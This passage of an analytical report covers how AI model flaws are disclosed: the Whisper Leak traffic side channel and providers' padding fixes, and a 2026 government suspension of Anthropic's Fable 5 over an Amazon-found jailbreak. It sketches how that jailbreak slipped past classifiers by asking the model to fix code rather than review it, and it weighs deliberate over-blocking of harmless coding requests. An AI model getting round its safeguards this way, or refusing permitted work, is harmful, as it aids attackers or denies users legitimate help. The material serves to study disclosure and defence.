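OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August 2025, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October. OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation", filled with random text, to each piece of a streamed answer, and Microsoft copied the idea. Mistral named its field "p", the name Cloudflare had given its own filler in 2024. Microsoft, which had rated the flaw as moderately severe, was the last of the four to act, although the researchers worked there. The other providers declined to act or did not answer despite several reminders.

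The researchers waited until 7 November to announce the flaw so that willing companies could finish. That was between 130 and 159 days after the first reports, so the companies had more than the customary 90 days but less than the seven months that chip makers spent on Spectre. Their job was also easier because each company could act without waiting for anyone else, unlike the Linux developers of 2017, and could copy a padding scheme that had been public for over a year.

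That makes the uneven response harder to excuse. The Ben-Gurion attack had been public since March 2024, along with a cheap mitigation, but most of the models tested still sent one unpadded token at a time. Providers pay for the extra traffic the mitigation creates, while the harm falls on users, who cannot tell that anyone is watching them. Four companies acted within months of a private report from researchers who intended to publish. The report probably prompted them, though nobody can know what they would have done without it.

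Nobody could force the remaining providers to act. The researchers could publish, but they named only the companies that had acted, so those that had refused faced no public consequences. Project Zero's deadlines work partly because it names the late vendor when it publishes the flaw. Leaving out the names might keep attackers from going straight to unprotected services, but the benefit is small, because anyone can record their own conversation with a chatbot and check whether the packets carry padding, and the researchers had released their code. Ordinary users lost more from the omission, because Microsoft advised them to prefer providers that had introduced mitigations but named only four.

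Microsoft's security response centre helped contact the vendors, and one of its employees, Jim Hull, managed the notifications. McDonald and Bar Or mention no neutral coordinator such as CERT/CC. Microsoft found the flaw, coordinated the response and repaired its own service, while competing with several of the companies it was warning. The arrangement worked for the companies that cooperated, and a university team would have struggled to match Microsoft's contacts. But an independent coordinator could have published every vendor's status, as CERT/CC does for ordinary software flaws, without seeming to attack a competitor.

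### Apps beyond the providers' reach

Some companies missing from Microsoft's list had their own defences. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed seven common ways of offering a language model to users and found full protection in only one, the chat sites that large companies run themselves, including those for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These sites send several tokens together in packets padded to thousands of bytes.

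Many people use a model through another company's app, such as a medical or legal assistant. The provider sends the model's answer to the app's server, which decrypts it, strips out any padding and streams the text to the user. The provider's padding protects only the first connection, but someone on the user's Wi-Fi network watches the second. The app's developer has to add padding separately, and the popular toolkits for building chat pages did not support it.

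Zhang and colleagues tested the difference with questions on ten medical topics. OpenAI's programming interface sent about two tokens per packet, and their classifier identified the right topic from its traffic 73% of the time. When they put a chat page built with a common toolkit in front of the same model, the figure rose to 92%, because the page sent tokens one by one. They also reconstructed whole conversations, recovering about 70% of the information on average. An attacker must first send thousands of similar questions to the same app, so the threat comes from someone targeting a particular app. Their survey lists Cloudflare as the only company padding its programming interface, so it seems to describe the situation before OpenAI's change in August.

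OpenAI's padding is on by default, but developers who trust the network between their app and OpenAI can turn it off to save bandwidth, according to *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a page of OpenAI's programming documentation.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models for *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. From the packets alone, their classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time. It also sorted prompts into six categories, such as summarising or writing code, with 76.7% accuracy, against 17% for guessing. The researchers could often tell what kind of task a team of AI agents was working on from one agent's traffic. They ran the models on their own machines, so their results show that the underlying leak persists but do not test the padding that OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft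 introduced.

The history of similar defences suggests that padding alone may not last. For years, researchers have tried to stop eavesdroppers from working out which websites people visit over encrypted connections. According to *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026), attackers used timing to beat a defence that gave packets a fixed length, and used packet size and direction to beat another that added random delays. The padding on streamed answers disguises their size but does not change their timing. McDonald and Bar Or expected a similar back-and-forth between attackers and defenders, and warned that better attacks could make the remaining leak practical to exploit again.

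## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak, June 2026

Model providers that ignored the reports about Whisper Leak faced no consequences. By contrast, in June 2026 the US government used export controls against Anthropic over a reported jailbreak, and the company took its two newest models offline for everyone. This was the first time the government had used these powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security.

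### A release that depended on filters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which the company says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has few safeguards, and only members of Project Glasswing could use it. Through Glasswing, Anthropic gives such models to companies that run important systems so they can repair their software before criminals attack it. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Anthropic relied on safeguards to restrict its hacking abilities.

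Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers as a particularly important part of those safeguards. They are meant to allow ordinary programming but block requests that mainly help criminals, such as writing ransomware, and requests that are dangerous to answer without proof of who is asking, such as developing a working attack. Because no classifier can draw these lines exactly, Anthropic set its classifiers to block anything that did not look clearly safe, including many requests it knew were probably harmless. It calls this deliberate over-blocking the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

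Anthropic had said at the launch that it was probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. According to CNAS, the safety report for Fable 5 disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so it presumably did not consider the institute's method universal.

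A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). An executive order of 2 June had called for a formal way to assess models' hacking abilities, but agencies had until August to set it up.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found the jailbreak. They were testing Fable 5 in the days after its release, got past its filters and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with the White House about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that the hacking abilities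 of every company's leading models worried him.

Axios reported instead that Amazon called officials that evening specifically to share its report. At least five other companies also called senior officials that night or the next morning.

One official said the administration spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other companies' models could do the same things, and it left its own models running.

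At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so the rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick this meant the model could not stay available, and Lutnick replied that this was the point.

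The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* noted that Lutnick had cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, to justify restricting all foreigners. An export to someone inside the United States also requires a "release" that reveals the technology, and a Fable user sees only the model's answers. Commerce could reply that a rival can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers, but the export rules exempt compiled software from this kind of control even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the original code. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

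### Did Anthropic refuse to repair the flaw?

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, responded for the government in a post on X on 13 June. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak of the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks added that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be called anything but serious. He said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and would lift the controls once Anthropic repaired the flaw.

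Anthropic responded on the evening of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the jailbreak narrow and not universal, and said it had confirmed that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same level of ability. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence and had not explained the security concern in its letter. Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It argued that requiring every company to withdraw a model over a narrow jailbreak would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

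According to both accounts, Anthropic declined to withdraw the model on Friday afternoon, but it is less clear that the company refused to repair it. Nobody can train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes, so a demand to fix the flaw or remove the model in that time was in practice a demand to remove it. The government's complaint about Anthropic's attitude has more support. Amazon had told Anthropic about the jailbreak before officials got involved, and Anthropic had judged it minor. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

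Concerns other than the jailbreak may have contributed to the suspension. Herrera and Nolan relayed a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved to use Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Suspicions about Chinese access would explain why the letter also covered Mythos 5, since a way round Fable's filters is no reason to withdraw a model that has few filters. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

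### What the jailbreak produced

Amazon's report was not public, but Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, who co-authored the international standards for disclosing security flaws and runs Luta Security, a company that helps others manage them. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had tested Fable 5 on code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but fixed it when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that test the repairs.

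Anthropic later confirmed that the model had identified several flaws and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. This is compatible with Moussouris's description, because testing a repair means attempting the attack and checking that it fails, and the same attack may succeed on an unrepaired program. Moussouris concluded that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for the people who defend computer systems.

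Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the single exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a stake in the results, since the report had led to the suspension of its main product, but the government published nothing to contradict them.

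The tests don't show whether the same request would also get Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, which was the government's fear. The researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted, so it is no surprise that ordinary models found them. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported lifting the ban, made the best objection to Anthropic's argument: if a bear gets out of its cage and eats only two flowers, the keeper should still worry that it got out.

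To settle this, Mowshowitz proposed asking Fable 5 to fix real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos had found and weaker models had missed, without telling it where to look. If Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8, the jailbreak would have given an attacker no advantage. He expected that result because he thought the model had simply done what it was meant to do. Anthropic's account of 30 June compares models only on Amazon's examples, so its statement that the technique exposed no Mythos-level ability is well supported for those examples but untested beyond them.

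### Nineteen days offline

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks by Sunday 14 June, but the talks ended two days later with the controls still in place. Press accounts said that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which no company knows how to build. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision.

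Access to Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June, a letter from Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give it to a list of approved organisations. The list covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed restricted. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

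In between, Anthropic added a new classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic said that the answers that still got through might lack the detail an attacker needs. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the new safeguards and the old ones that had prompted the ban, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

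The new classifier inconvenienced programmers, because it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained after the relaunch that coding tasks had become more restricted. Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work but published no figure for the extra refusals. Even a small increase could block many harmless requests. Suppose programmers send ten million coding requests a day, 100 of them from attackers using Amazon's technique, and the new classifier wrongly blocks one more harmless request in 200. It would stop 99 attacks a day and wrongly block about 50,000 more harmless requests, roughly 500 for each attack stopped.

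An attacker whom the classifier stops still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which by Anthropic's own tests could find every flaw in Amazon's report and write the same exploit. The repair therefore doesn't hinder anyone trying to repeat what Amazon did. It is useful only if the technique would also have worked on harder flaws, which Anthropic denies. It also only mitigates one variant, but that was enough for the government to lift the controls.

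### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Part of the dispute was over what counted as a "serious" jailbreak, which the industry had no agreed way to measure. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version soon after Fable 5 returned. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic proposed rating jailbreaks by adding up their scores on four dimensions.

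| Dimension | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes even experts well beyond their existing tools | Public tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
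| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would get that rating. An evaluator who shared the government's fear would give it more than zero for capability gain, and it would then also score highly for discoverability, because the press has since published the wording. The dispute is therefore about capability gain, the first dimension, and the scale doesn't settle it.

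Anthropic illustrates that dimension with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month would have rated highly. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense as a measure of harm, but a company's rating then depends partly on what its competitors release. If one developer releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models are rated less severe.

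Evaluators can raise a jailbreak's rating but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that the developer has no prospect of mitigating the jailbreak because it exploits something fundamental in the model. For the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that criminals are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic commits to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity, but it does not commit to withdrawing the model.

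Before Anthropic published its draft, CNAS had also proposed four dimensions. Two are nearly the same as Anthropic's: how widely a jailbreak works and how many people can get hold of it. CNAS also wanted to measure whether a jailbreak keeps working through long, multi-step tasks, which matters a great deal for hacking and which Anthropic's scale doesn't measure separately. The larger difference is that CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency do the scoring, by reproducing each reported attack and trying it on other companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave supported Anthropic's scale but complained that developers grade reports about their own products and have reasons to play them down. A government test of Amazon's examples on GPT-5.5 might have taken a day, since Anthropic had made that comparison by the evening of the shutdown.

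Anthropic also opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a site where companies receive reports of security flaws. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic does not pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the terms as much more open than usual. They attributed this to outside pressure, because Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks about biological and chemical weapons still requires participants to keep secrecy.

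### One bypass as grounds for withdrawal

Every leading model can be jailbroken, so a rule that took a product off the market after one demonstrated jailbreak would remove them all. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. This was a far broader failure than the one Amazon reported, but the model stayed on sale. An administration official explained the different treatment to Axios by saying that other models do not reach the level Mythos set.

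This rule is coherent, and stronger than Anthropic acknowledged in its statement. Anthropic justified releasing Fable 5 by saying that its filters held back abilities too dangerous for general use, so a failure of those filters counts against the release in a way that a failure in a weaker model would not. But under this rule the jailbreak has to reach the dangerous abilities, and nobody showed that Amazon's did. Officials could not have known for certain on 12 June whether it did, so it was fair to pause for a few days to check. That uncertainty was still a poor reason to keep Mythos 5 from the companies that were using it to repair their software.

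In January 2018, by contrast, the vulnerable processors stayed in use while their makers added mitigations, and CERT/CC withdrew its advice to replace them after a day. The evidence of danger was much stronger then, since researchers had used Meltdown to read stored passwords. But nobody could have done without the processors, and for Spectre there was no safe replacement to buy. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off in an evening and back on in a day, and most of its customers could use another model in the meantime. Suspending it was therefore much less disruptive and needed less evidence to justify it.

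Jailbreaks also differ from processor flaws in who is at risk. The owner of a vulnerable laptop could decide whether to accept a slower machine to avoid a small risk to their own files. Someone who jailbreaks a model to attack a hospital endangers other people, and the hospital has no say in which model the attacker uses. Governments therefore have a better reason to intervene over jailbreaks than they had over processors.

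The condition for ending the suspension is harder to defend. If regulators had barred Intel from selling chips until it stopped one Spectre attack, they would have had to bar it again when the next attack was found. Anthropic expects people to keep finding jailbreaks of Fable 5, most of them minor. A government that asked for a new classifier each time would repeatedly take the model offline, and the model would refuse more harmless requests each time it came back.

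CNAS lists several options milder than a full shutdown, from patching the jailbreak to limiting access to users who have proved their identity. Fable 5 could already pass requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so Anthropic could have sent every request to repair code there while the two sides examined Amazon's report. Programmers would have temporarily lost much of what they wanted from Fable 5, but everyone else could have kept using it.

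## Where the precedent holds and where it fails

The US government lifted its controls on Fable 5 after Anthropic blocked a single technique, although Anthropic expects people to keep finding others. Processor makers and kernel developers have dealt with new variants of Spectre and Meltdown since 2018, and much of what they learned applies to language models.

Ulaa's *The Spectre of AI*, a blog post from a company that sells a browser to businesses, makes the comparison directly. It argues that speculative execution makes processors fast and understanding context makes language models useful, so nobody can remove either flaw without losing the benefit. But the post describes processors that run code "before checking if they should", which fits Meltdown better than Spectre, and Intel repaired Meltdown. The post also dismisses limits on a model's powers because they make it less useful, then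 recommends them a few paragraphs later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave compare model flaws with software vulnerabilities in general, as do Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *FLARE-AI*.

### Telling the people who can help, and letting them talk

The chip makers' clearest mistake in 2017 was not telling people who could have written or installed defences, such as the x86 maintainers of Linux, Debian and Joyent. The lesson also applies to language models, but whom to tell depends on the flaw. Jailbreaks are mostly for the model's developer to deal with, so someone who finds one needs to tell perhaps a dozen companies. The most useful defences against prompt injection are in the products that businesses build on the models, and nobody has a list of those businesses. Preamble reported prompt injection only to OpenAI in 2022. No private notice could have reached everyone building on GPT-3, so publishing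 earlier, with advice on limiting what the model could do, would have served them better.

For Whisper Leak, the toolkits for building chat apps were a convenient middle layer for disclosure. Notifying the makers of a few toolkits might have protected more people than notifying thousands of app developers.

It makes sense to let those people talk to each other about both kinds of flaw. Intel kept the Linux suppliers apart, and they wrote competing patches. The Linux kernel's *Embargoed hardware issues* now asks a company that reports a hardware flaw to list everyone it has told or ought to tell, so that the developers can contact them. If the developers want to bring in an expert who isn't on that list, the company has five working days to object, and silence counts as consent. Intel had not told Debian or Oracle about Spectre and Meltdown, but by October 2025 each had a named contact to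 advise on the process.

Model developers have no common rules like these, but Microsoft copied OpenAI's padding within two months, so developers can learn from each other's defences.

### Short embargoes and published risks

An embargo is worth its risks only while someone is building a defence. Microcode updates took months and Whisper Leak's padding took less time, but for adversarial suffixes there was no defence to finish. The advice to keep wide embargoes short therefore applies to language models too, and the right length for them is usually even shorter. Kernel developers also ask companies not to prolong an embargo to suit a conference talk.

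Planning for a leak is just as important. In 2018, Spectre and Meltdown became public early, before Intel could brief governments as planned. In June 2026, the White House learned of a jailbreak before Anthropic and the government had agreed how to respond to one. An agreed fallback, such as a temporary switch to a weaker model, might have prevented the shutdown.

Companies should also publish the risk that remains after mitigation. This matters more for models than for chips, because researchers can buy a chip and measure how much it leaks, while users of a hosted model can't inspect its filters. Microsoft's researchers published their scores for Whisper Leak, so readers could judge the company's assurance. Anthropic published how often its new classifier stops Amazon's technique but not how many extra harmless requests it blocks, so its customers can't judge the trade-off.

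### Variants, and what a successful attack can reach

New variants of a class-wide flaw are likely to appear after a mitigation. Researchers published a way past retpoline after four years, past jmp2ret after one and past saferet after three. Repairs for language model flaws can fail much sooner, as when Perplexity's first repair of its Comet browser lasted a day.

That makes a standing process even more necessary, and model developers are behind the Linux kernel community in setting one up. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers run some reward programmes for only a month or two and limit them to particular products or methods of attack. Someone who finds a flaw when no programme is running has to start without an established process, as the Linux developers did in 2017.

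When the cause of a flaw remains, the best defence is often to limit what a successful attack can reach. Chrome's site isolation does this for Spectre, and CaMeL and ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode do it for prompt injection. This is the most useful lesson from processors for people building AI agents.

The precedent helps little against jailbreaks, because the harm is in the answer itself. A developer can restrict its most capable model to approved users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. But once someone has working instructions for a weapon, no software boundary can contain those instructions.

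### Agreeing on what the flaw is

Engineers rarely argue about whether a processor has leaked data, because the rules that separate programs from each other, and websites from each other within a browser, are exact. A stranger who obtains another customer's password, for example, has clearly bypassed one of those rules.

There was no such agreement about the Fable 5 jailbreak. David Sacks called it serious, while Anthropic called the behaviour "a borderline case" for its safeguards. Katie Moussouris told The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison quoted, that it was "the model working as intended" for defenders.

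Cattell and colleagues proposed a substitute for the missing specification. Each developer would publish what its system is for and which failures it does not promise to prevent, and an independent panel would settle disputes between developers and the people who report flaws. In one example, the maker of a malware detector promises that it wrongly flags no more than one harmless file in 1,000 and misses no more than one malicious file in 10. Such a promise suits a program with one job, but it is hard to see how to write one for a language model that "does not help attackers" when a defender and an attacker can make the same request.

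Prompt injection is easier to define. Cattell and colleagues noted that Microsoft's reward programme excluded prompt injections unless they reached other users' private information. An injection that reaches this information breaks an access rule, and anyone can check the leaked data.

Flaws in language models are also harder to prove than flaws in processors. Attacks on processors often fail, and the MIT exploit found the password file only half the time, but one correct password is enough to prove the flaw. One bad answer from a model may be a fluke, so *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, recommends that reports state how often the bad output appears.

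Confirming a repair takes statistics too. If an attack worked once in 100 tries before the repair, it must fail about 300 times in a row afterward before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

### Chips, hosted models and downloaded weights

People keep processors for years, and chip makers can change the ones they have already sold only as far as the microcode allows. Anthropic, by contrast, took Fable 5 offline in an evening. Developers who host their own models can protect users without waiting for them to install anything, so they need less secrecy about flaws than chip makers did.

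Flaws in downloaded weights (the numbers that make up a model) are harder to mitigate than flaws in chips, because someone who downloaded Llama to misuse it will not install an update from Meta. A private report can help Meta with its next model, and companies that host Llama can add filters, but nothing protects the public from the copies already in circulation. The developer can reduce the risk from those copies only before releasing the model.

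New chips also gave buyers an assurance that retraining a model does not. The original Meltdown attack still fails on the redesigned chips, although L1TF and MDS showed how narrow this assurance was. Retraining only makes a model less likely to give bad answers, mostly to prompts that resemble the training examples.

Cattell and colleagues warned that a problem solved in one version of a model may return in the next. They proposed keeping the evidence from each accepted report and retesting it periodically, which would take little work because a script can send the old prompts to every new version.

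### Months of expert work, or a few typed sentences

Sibert, Porras and Lindell described the cache channel in 1995, and more than two decades passed before specialists at Google, security companies and universities combined it with speculative execution.

Jailbreaks usually take far less work to find. Zou's team needed at most 30 seconds to reword a request that the model kept refusing, and Amazon's researchers began by asking Fable 5 to fix code instead of reviewing it. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed only about a day's work to jailbreak even the well-defended system they tested.

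The main assumption behind an embargo is that the finder discovered the flaw before criminals did. That is plausible when discovery takes rare expertise and months of effort, but doubtful when it takes an afternoon, as it can with a jailbreak. Keeping the existence of a jailbreak secret therefore achieves less than keeping Spectre secret did.

Publishing a processor attack mainly informs people who could adapt it to a particular machine, whereas anyone with a chat window can paste in a jailbreak. Developers and finders therefore have a good reason to withhold a jailbreak's exact wording at least until a filter blocks it.

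### Flaws that language models find

Language models have also made ordinary software flaws easier to find, and open-source developers disagree about how this affects embargoes. The subject came up in April 2026 on oss-security, a public mailing list. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Jeremy Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for several large projects, described a "deluge" of reports from people using language models. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find anything a model had found, and to stop handling such reports in secret.

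Jacob Bachmeyer replied in the same thread that developers should treat these flaws as already public, because a model that finds a bug for an honest researcher can also find it for a criminal. He also thought using a cloud model to write the patch broke the embargo, since criminals would try to break into such services. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel maintainer, said he now released fixes promptly and left unnecessary details out of the public description. He argued that a determined person could find the same flaws by running a small model several times.

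The strongest evidence came from people who receive vulnerability reports. Clemens Lang wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while the flaws were still under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman said that the kernel team saw duplicate reports within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

Greg Dahlman disagreed with treating all such discoveries alike, since someone might have found a flaw with a small model on a desktop computer, or Anthropic might have spent tens of thousands of dollars on computing to find it. He added that dropping the embargo interrupts developers more often and does not produce a fix any sooner. Another participant, whom Bachmeyer quoted in May, argued that public reports help attackers and put pressure on volunteers, who can handle private reports at their own pace.

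Stanley had practical reasons for going public at once. The number of private reports was causing accidental leaks, developers were already using public models to work on secret flaws, and open reports would bring in more helpers. Colleagues answered that data typed into a model takes about six months to reach a new version, which is longer than his projects' 90-day limit. In his summary of the discussion, Stanley made no new rule but said he would keep reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful with public models.

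The kernel developers went further. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* documentation requires anyone who found a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find the same bug, "often on the same day". But the finder must not publish the code that triggers the bug, and should only mention that the code exists, so that maintainers can ask for it privately. Tom's Hardware reported that Torvalds called bugs found with AI "pretty much by definition not secret". Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, wrote that the maintainers of several DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, seemed to take a similar view of embargoes.

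The value of an embargo depends on how quickly others find the same flaw. The table gives the probability that nobody else finds the flaw before the embargo ends, assuming the chance of discovery is the same every day.

| Chance of rediscovery per day | 7 days | 14 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| 1% | 93% | 87% | 40% |
| 10% | 48% | 23% | less than 0.01% |

The bottom row is closer to what the kernel developers describe. Most of the other people who find these flaws are probably honest, since they report them, but criminals who find the same flaws do not.

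The kernel's rule suits software that developers can repair in days. It would be much harder to apply to a processor flaw, whose defences take months, and the kernel's separate process for hardware flaws still relies on an embargo. Participants in that process may not use shared systems such as an employer's build servers, which presumably rules out cloud language models too. If a cheap model could find the next Spectre, chip makers would have to publish without a defence or hope that nobody else had run the same search.

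The kernel's compromise of announcing the flaw but withholding the working attack looks sensible for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose nearly the same compromise. They would let non-disclosure agreements cover full prompts and harmful answers, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period.

### Where a jailbreak report can go

Few developers offer outsiders a proper way to report a jailbreak. The table summarises what Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026.

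| Developer | Route for jailbreaks | Terms or result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reward programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Admission by application, non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | Similar reward programme | Admission by application, non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | Open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | No agreement and no payment |
| Google | Buttons and a legal form inside its products | No way to describe the method |
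| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | E-mail address | Only an automatic reply to one serious report |
| Meta | Security programme excludes jailbreaks | |

Barton-Cooper sent the report that received an automatic reply from SpaceXAI in October 2025. It included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. This is one case, from someone who campaigns for better reporting channels, but an e-mail address that sends only an automatic reply is a poor substitute for a process for handling reports.

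The non-disclosure agreements also cause a problem when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Anthropic's programme forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks outside it without consent, even resolved ones, and OpenAI's agreement covers all findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer. If an agreement prevents this, the company that hears first decides who else may know, as Intel did with the Linux suppliers. That company has little incentive to pass the report on, because doing so would help a competitor and reveal its own weakness.

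Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from answering unsolicited reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. By that reasoning, a company is safest if it doesn't reply. This motive is plausible, but nobody has shown that it explains any particular company's behaviour.

Companies can share jailbreaks privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that its members were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says they signed an agreement in March 2025 that covers jailbreaks, and its *Progress Update* says members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the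 arrangement.

The Forum's membership is the more obvious limit. McDonald and Bar Or tested models on 11 companies' services for Whisper Leak, and six of those companies, including xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, are not members. Four companies responded with new defences, including two of the non-members, xAI and Mistral.

### One form for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and one form had 7 fields while another had 53. They found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models probably had the same flaw. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), a conscientious person who finds a flaw might want to tell a dozen organisations, and filling in the forms could take a day or more.

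Their answer is FLARE-AI, a free tool that works as follows.

1. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool refers the finder to the proper authorities and does not accept the report.
2. The finder fills in a form with six required fields and up to 30 in total.
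3. The tool produces a standard report that other software can read, and suggests developers, coordinators and databases that should receive it.
4. The finder downloads the report and chooses where to send it.

One place to report such a flaw is CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, its experts check whether other vendors' products share the weakness and, if necessary, arrange disclosure with them. They can also add the flaw to the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and publish a note about it. CERT/CC would be the neutral coordinator that Whisper Leak lacked.

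At its release on 1 July 2026, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It reduces the work of telling a dozen companies about a flaw, but the finder still has to choose the recipients, and nobody has to act on the reports they receive.

### The clearinghouse proposal

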